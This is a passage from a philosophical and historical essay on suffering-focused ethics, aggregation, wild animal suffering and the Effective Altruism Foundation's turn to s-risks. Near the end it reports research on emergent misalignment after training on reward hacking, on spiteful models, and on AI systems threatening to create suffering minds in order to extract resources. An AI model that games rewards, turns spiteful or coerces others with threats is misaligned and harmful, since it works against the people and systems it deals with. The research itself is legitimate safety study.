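He is right about infinity, but the argument doesn't need it. Suppose that at each of a thousand steps, two people with the slightly milder pain are worse than one person with the slightly stronger pain. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, and if doubling both sides of a comparison doesn't reverse it, then 2^1000 pinpricks are worse than one agony. No step assigns a number to any pain. The defender has to reject one of these principles or deny that, at every step, doubling the number of people makes up for the slightly milder pain. She may reasonably say that the point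 where this fails is vague, and Vinding cites Knutsson's work on many-valued logic here. Vagueness makes the threshold less arbitrary, but she still has to say that somewhere along the series, numbers stop making up for small differences in pain.

Contestabile would instead use a steep curve, on which the happiness needed to outweigh suffering grows so fast that outweighing it becomes practically impossible. This avoids the jump. But if the curve only ensures that ten billion happy people can't outweigh one sufferer, a population a billion times larger might, and Bostrom and Beckstead had populations of that size in mind.

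Rejecting the threshold also has drawbacks. Mogensen derives it by assuming that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. He thinks we could plausibly give up the first assumption, but a slightly weaker threshold view would still follow. The remaining ways to avoid the threshold are to accept that enough lives barely not worth living are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony, or that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of barely bad ones. Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold, and treats its implications for extinction as a possible reason to accept one of these claims.

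Mogensen is also unmoved by Le Guin's story of the tortured child, which Gloor cites in support of the intuition about torture. Mogensen thinks readers object to using an innocent child as a means to other people's happiness. When he imagines the child in a distant country, where the city doesn't benefit from her misery but would have to give up its happiness to rescue her, he no longer has the intuition. Ord makes a similar point about utopias that depend on forced suffering. If they are right, the story is evidence against exploitation but provides little evidence about how much happiness it takes to outweigh pain.

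### When small pains add up

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that many standard counterexamples to the view have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, so they do little to decide between the two. His own main example, which the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes in a reply, applies strict negative utilitarianism to a very large population. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks and there are more than a trillion people, a negative utilitarian must choose the outcome with the torture.

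This is a bigger problem for the view than Ord's rose thorn, because someone concerned above all with suffering picks the only outcome with severe suffering. Vinding replies that classical utilitarians face worse cases, which may be true but doesn't make this choice any more attractive. Threshold views on which pinpricks never add up to torture avoid this choice, as does Contestabile's view, since a century of bliss with a pinprick at the end is an excellent life.

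Someone might also deny that a pinprick is suffering. In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious (2025) examines the claim, common in medical ethics, that suffering has special moral significance. He defines suffering as distress at a threat to something one cares about, so a pinprick that threatens nothing one cares about would be pain without suffering. But this definition may also exclude the agony of an animal too simple to care about anything beyond the moment.

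### Mannino on whether numbers count

Gustafsson's example depends on adding up tiny pains in different people, a step that Mannino's later work addresses. In his early forum comments he recommended utilitarianism, which adds up harms and benefits. The Parmenides Foundation lists among his later publications a handbook chapter whose title means "Critique of Aggregationism: Does the Number Count?" It appeared as "Aggregationsskepsis", or scepticism about aggregation, in *Handbuch Utilitarismus*, edited by Andrić and Gesang. A neighbouring chapter, *Aggregierung und Maximierung* (Lumer, 2025), dates the electronic edition to 2025 and the printed one to 2026. Another of Mannino's chapters, for a volume on altruism, distinguishes "aggregative and non-aggregative variants" and has "the indeterminacy of altruism" in its title. This suggests that wanting to help others doesn't by itself commit anyone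 to adding up their interests.

The clearest application is triage, the choice of whom to treat when there isn't enough for everyone. Mannino published a book on triage in 2021. That year, he and six co-authors, with Mannino as first author, used parts of it in a statement for the Hans-Albert-Institut criticising the German Ethics Council's pandemic recommendations. They wrote that a utilitarian comparison of remaining life-years can leave an older patient without any chance of rescue, because saving her produces less value, but that comparing life-years between patients doesn't require utilitarian weighing.

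Suppose a young patient would live another 60 years if saved, and seven older patients another 10 years each. A utilitarian adds up the life-years and saves the seven, because 70 is more than 60. Someone who also gives weight to life-years but compares the patients one at a time may save the young patient instead, because none of the seven stands to lose as much as she does.

The triage statement is a joint text, and a handbook chapter on scepticism can explain doubts its author doesn't fully share. Still, Mannino now treats aggregation as needing defence and no longer relies on utilitarianism to decide who gets treatment. Neither the statement nor the titles of his chapters commit him to negative utilitarianism, or to giving suffering special weight over other serious losses.

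Limits on aggregation vary in strength. *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity* (Spiegel, 2025) returns to the philosopher John Taurek's question of whether we should save the greater number when we can't save everyone. Taurek thought that greater numbers alone give us no reason to do so. Applied to pain, his view lets us relieve one person's agony rather than a million headaches, but it is a poor basis for reducing suffering on a large scale because it gives us no more reason to relieve two people's agony than one person's. The Relevance View, which Van Gils discusses in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, is more moderate. It allows us to add up claims only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Two people's agony then outweighs one person's, but no number of headaches outweighs even one person's agony.

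So limits on aggregation can give severe suffering priority over any number of trivial benefits without making happiness worthless. But they protect people against severe losses of every kind. A young woman about to lose sixty good years may have a stronger claim than someone facing an hour of terrible pain, though a suffering-focused philosopher might disagree. The limits also don't explain Mannino's asymmetry about new lives unless we add that only people who will exist have claims. Then a miserable person could complain that we created her, while a happy person we never created could not complain.

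Whether Ord's worse-for-everyone argument applies depends on who has the claims. If they belong to persons, each of us may accept pain for the sake of later happiness, and the argument does not apply. If they belong to person-moments, the moments of torture in Gloor's example have a complaint that no number of blissful moments can answer, even if the person herself would gladly accept the trade, and Ord's argument applies in full. Mannino had raised the idea of person-moments in 2013, but the triage statement compares persons by the years of life each has left.

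## What the view meant for the Effective Altruism Foundation's priorities

Mannino argued for helping wild animals in more detail than for any other cause, and did so without asking readers to give suffering extra weight. *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (Mannino, 2015) reviews *Zoopolis*, a 2011 book by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka on the political rights of animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as sovereign communities that have a right to their territory, as nations do. Mannino, who signed the review as FRI's executive director, asked whether some of these communities are failed states that call for humanitarian intervention. He thought the answer depended on how bad life in the wild is, whether intervening would make it better or worse, and how far we are obliged to help at all.

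### How bad life in the wild is

If a population stays about the same size, each parent leaves one surviving offspring on average. A lioness might have 20 cubs, of which about two survive and 18 die before they can breed. Mannino took his figures from a 1979 book by Fred Hapgood. The last column of the table is calculated from those figures, assuming that two offspring survive per female.

| Animal | Offspring of one female | Share that die before breeding |
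|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20 | 90% |
| Pigeon | 150 | 98.7% |
| Mouse | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Trout | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Cod | 1,000,000 or more | at least 99.9998% |

Biologists call species that have few offspring and look after them K-selected, and species that have huge numbers of offspring r-selected. Mannino argued that people picture K-selected animals when they think of nature, although r-selected ones are far more common. A typical wild animal would then be born, struggle with its siblings over too little food, and soon die a gruesome death.

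The arithmetic shows how many young die, but not when they die or what they feel. Donaldson and Kymlicka observe that most amphibian and reptile eggs never hatch, and an egg presumably feels nothing. Mannino's argument also requires that most of these animals are sentient by the time they die and that their deaths are painful.

Mannino deliberately set aside population ethics, where philosophers disagree about whether enough happiness can outweigh the extreme suffering of some members of a population. But he thought it uncontroversial that an enormous population is a catastrophe if almost all its members die very painfully just after birth, a claim that a symmetric utilitarian can accept.

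She might still want to do the sum. Suppose a million cod fry each suffer for one minute as they die, or about 1.9 years in total, and the two survivors enjoy ten years each. The total is negative only if a minute of dying is more than about ten times as bad as a minute of adult life is good. That is easy to believe, and an adult cod's life may not be pleasant at all, but her verdict depends on guesses about what fish experience. Someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight of happiness would call the outcome bad even if the intensities were equal. The conclusion doesn't require a suffering-focused premise here, but such a premise makes it much harder to overturn.

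### Autonomy, fallibility and the duty to help

Kymlicka had already given his view in a January 2014 interview with Mannino, *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, on the blog of the Swiss group GBS Schweiz. He agreed that suffering in nature matters, and said that a general rule of leaving animals alone would be speciesist, since hardly anyone rejects all duties to help humans. But he worried that if we guaranteed a species its food, it would multiply and threaten other species, which we would then have to protect as well. Eventually we would be fencing species off from one another and running nature as a zoo. Kymlicka rejected this as a violation of animals' right to live autonomously, even if we could manage it. He accepted one-off help, such as a vaccine against a new parasite or a hiker making a noise to scare off a predator.

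Kymlicka also conceded that a species that has huge numbers of offspring and doesn't care for them resembles a "chronically failed state", and that the principled case for its sovereignty is weak. But fish, birds and mammals depend on those offspring for food. If frogs had fewer tadpoles, we might have to find other food for the animals that eat tadpoles, and so interfere with creatures that can benefit from sovereignty.

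In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka add that humans are fallible and have a poor record of intervening in nature. Mannino answered that nobody has a bad record of intervening for the animals' own sake. That is true, but there is little record of success either. He also argued that we underrate the harm of doing nothing because people are biased towards omissions and the status quo. His boldest reply was that it is hard to make things worse when nearly all the young already die horribly. The proportion who die can barely rise, but the number can rise a great deal, and a botched intervention that left more r-selected animals in the world would make things worse by Mannino's own standard.

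His practical proposal was cautious. He wanted a large research programme in welfare biology, the study of how well animals' lives go, followed by a long phase of small trials. Depending on the results, larger interventions might follow, such as fertility control across species or a gradual shift from r-selected to K-selected animals, as long as this didn't endanger global stability.

Mannino argued that consistency gives us a duty to help animals. If we shouldn't harm them because harm is bad for them, we have the same reason to help them, since going without help is bad for them too. He adapted Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond to a drowning piglet. He accepted that large-scale help would harm some animals, but argued that humanitarian intervention also harms some people, and few reject it in every case. An earlier, unsigned post on the same blog, GBS Schweiz's *Crucial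 Questions in the Debate about Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, compared such harm to diverting a runaway trolley, which kills one person but saves more.

Mannino also thought it safer to help, because helping is certainly not a moral error while failing to help might be. Kymlicka would deny this, because helping can also be a serious wrong if large-scale management violates animals' autonomy. The two men agreed on much of the ethics, and Mannino thought they disagreed mainly about what life in the wild is like and our ability to improve it.

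### From GBS Switzerland to EAF's projects

Mannino's organisations started small. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, FRI relied entirely on volunteers in 2013 and spent $28,422 in 2014.

Most of EAF's other projects had little to do with how much weight suffering should get. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) persuaded professional poker players to donate to charities that effective altruists recommend, and Caviola puts the total at over $14 million. In 2018 it raised about $5.2 million, of which roughly a third went to organisations working on the long-term future. EAF also launched a ballot initiative in Zurich, which 70% of voters approved in 2019. The initiative increased the city's annual spending on development aid from about $3 million to $8 million and tied it to evidence of effectiveness.

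Sentience Politics campaigned for animals. The Parmenides Foundation lists two Sentience Politics policy papers from 2016 that Mannino co-wrote, one on cultured meat and one on fundamental rights for primates. Sentience Politics later left EAF and collected the 100,000 signatures needed to force a national vote on factory farming. EAF's project on wild animals also became independent and merged with another group in January 2019 to form the Wild Animal Initiative.

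A symmetric utilitarian could have supported every one of these projects. The group seems to have applied effective altruism broadly and taken animals unusually seriously, rather than deducing its causes from one theory of value. Mannino's role is clearest in the work on animals. EAF credited him with the ideas behind many of its activities but didn't say which, so it is unclear how much he contributed to REG, for example.

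### The 2015 paper on artificial intelligence

In November 2015, EAF issued a German discussion paper on AI with Mannino as first author and five co-authors, including Lukas Gloor and Thomas Metzinger (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015). An English summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2015), followed in December.

Mannino and his co-authors thought AI might surpass humans in every respect within the century. Such a system could have almost any goal, so it might pose an existential risk to humanity. They also warned of an arms race in which developers sacrifice safety for speed, and of mass unemployment within 10 to 20 years. They argued that a risk of very large damage deserves attention even when its probability is low.

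They wanted governments to fund safety research, make manufacturers invest more in reliability, and examine ideas such as a basic income. They opposed a ban on risky research because it would drive the work to countries with lower standards. They preferred international collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Only their last proposal was specifically about suffering. They wanted ethics commissions to supervise research on AI systems that might suffer, as such commissions already do for animal experiments. They were most concerned about neuromorphic systems, whose structure resembles that of the brain. It is unclear how likely they thought it was that AI systems could suffer. In one passage they wrote only that nobody can rule out conscious machines, but in the proposal itself they called it "likely" that certain systems could suffer.

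As in the *Zoopolis* review, Mannino relied on premises that people with very different views of happiness could share. EAF now marks the paper as out of date.

### Why FRI turned to s-risks

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has existed so far. Mannino and Beckstead had agreed in 2013 that most of what matters probably lies in the far future, and FRI's interest in s-risks builds on that point.

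Suppose again that the future will contain 10^16 lives, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them are miserable. Research that cut this risk by 1%, or by 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms, would prevent 100 billion miserable lives in expectation. A symmetric utilitarian would weigh this against the happy lives the same effort could create instead, but someone who gives no weight to creating happy lives would not.

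The calculation assumes that research can change such a small probability, which nobody can measure. It also depends on adding up harms across an enormous number of individuals, which Mannino later questioned.

AI matters for reducing suffering because digital minds could exist in far greater numbers than animals, and because powerful AI systems might come into conflict. EAF's researchers thought s-risks could arise from malice, accident or conflict, and considered conflict among the most important and neglected causes. They worried especially about threats. For example, one AI system might threaten to create suffering minds unless another system, which cares about suffering, hands over resources. If the threat fails, the first system may carry it out.

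One of their proposed remedies is a surrogate goal. The second system would adopt an extra, harmless goal, such as keeping a worthless token intact, and would give in to threats against the token as readily as to threats against minds. The first system could then gain just as much by threatening the token, and if bargaining broke down, only the token would be lost.

EAF moved towards this work gradually. Its staff had promoted their moral views publicly, but after feedback from other effective altruists they did less of this and researched s-risks more, which they considered more pressing anyway. At the end of 2018 they were still uncertain about the organisation's goals. In 2019 they worked mainly on AI conflict, moved the headquarters from Berlin to London and handed over community building in the German-speaking countries. For 2020 they budgeted $994,000 and planned to rename the organisation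 and not to expand REG further.

Mannino helped put AI on EAF's agenda, but he probably left in late 2016, and his successors decided to make s-risks its main work.

### The 2019 guidelines and the dispute about them

In 2019 EAF's managers and Beckstead wrote a pair of guidelines on how effective altruists should discuss the far future. Beckstead was by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist work. Mannino did not co-write either document, though Gloor and David Althaus, two of his co-authors on the AI paper, helped write EAF's.

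In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that a reader might try to cause human extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it if she thought the future would probably contain more bad than good, believed she should maximise expected value even against common sense and other people's wishes, and took her ideas literally enough to act on them. They expected any such attempt to fail or backfire, probably increasing suffering and discrediting everyone who works to reduce it.

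Vollmer and colleagues therefore asked writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks rather than how bad the future could be overall. They asked those who did discuss the larger question to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their own view. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. If honesty and cooperation conflicted, writers were to put honesty first. Vollmer and colleagues also said that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. For these researchers, the case for working on s-risks depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few others do it.

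Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked people worried about extinction to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a terrible future. He also asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the high value of creating many flourishing generations. Mannino had made a similar request of Muehlhauser six years earlier. Ord, Shulman and Bostrom endorsed the document, along with Open Philanthropy and several other organisations.

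In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, the grant would cover about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget. Open Philanthropy said it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work because speculative, suffering-focused ideas could do harm if people communicated them carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage work on goals that different value systems share. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators.

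Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was then a doctoral student in Stockholm, made the arrangement public in October 2019. He accused those involved of secretly suppressing pessimistic ideas and asked FRI to remove him from its website. According to Knutsson, EAF's co-director Stefan Torges had told him that they would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent" but would gain influence over more widely read texts, including a forthcoming book by Ord. Torges had also asked whether he would consider changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. Knutsson argued in that paper that classical utilitarians, too, may have to approve of killing everyone if happier beings would replace them, so he doubted that fear of violence fully explained guidelines aimed at pessimists.

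Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. He reports that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page and that Torges declined to discuss the matter. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons show that it cared how EAF communicated, and EAF expected the guidelines to make large funders more interested in s-risks. The guidelines probably helped EAF get the money, but the evidence doesn't establish that they were a formal condition.

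EAF published both documents in December 2019 and conceded that it should have sought feedback more systematically. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum still thought the exchange was unequal, because people worried about extinction had to mention terrible futures, which they should want to avoid anyway, while suffering-focused writers had to present the case against their own moral view. Vollmer replied that the two documents contained similar requests, and that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists.

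The critics have a point, although Beckstead did ask his side to flag its central moral assumption. Unlike Vollmer and colleagues, he didn't suggest setting out the best opposing arguments or circulating sensitive work privately instead of publishing it. Vollmer and colleagues feared violence, which may justify some of this difference, since a reader who believes the future will be bad has a more direct motive to end it. But their advice also discouraged peaceful arguments for giving extinction prevention lower priority, a conclusion Mannino had openly considered in 2013.

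### The Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 and 2026

FRI's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. It still lists Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among its funders. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes leadership changes that year and two main lines of research.

The first line of research is experimental and concerns the personas, or bundles of character traits, that language models acquire in training. The center's researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. They found that training on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can have this effect. It can also occur when the training data show no bad behaviour. The researchers also worked on inoculation prompting,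 which explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general trait. In unpublished work, they tested whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Spite matters for s-risks because a spiteful system might cause suffering on purpose.

The second line develops safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off however the bargaining goes. Surrogate goals are one example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center discussed proposals for AI companies at a workshop in February 2026 and published a research agenda in April. It has since begun testing whether models make unwise commitments that would rule out such improvements. The staff say very limited capacity is holding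 this work back, and they planned a four-week course for August to train more people. They have also narrowed their work on personas to malevolent ones.
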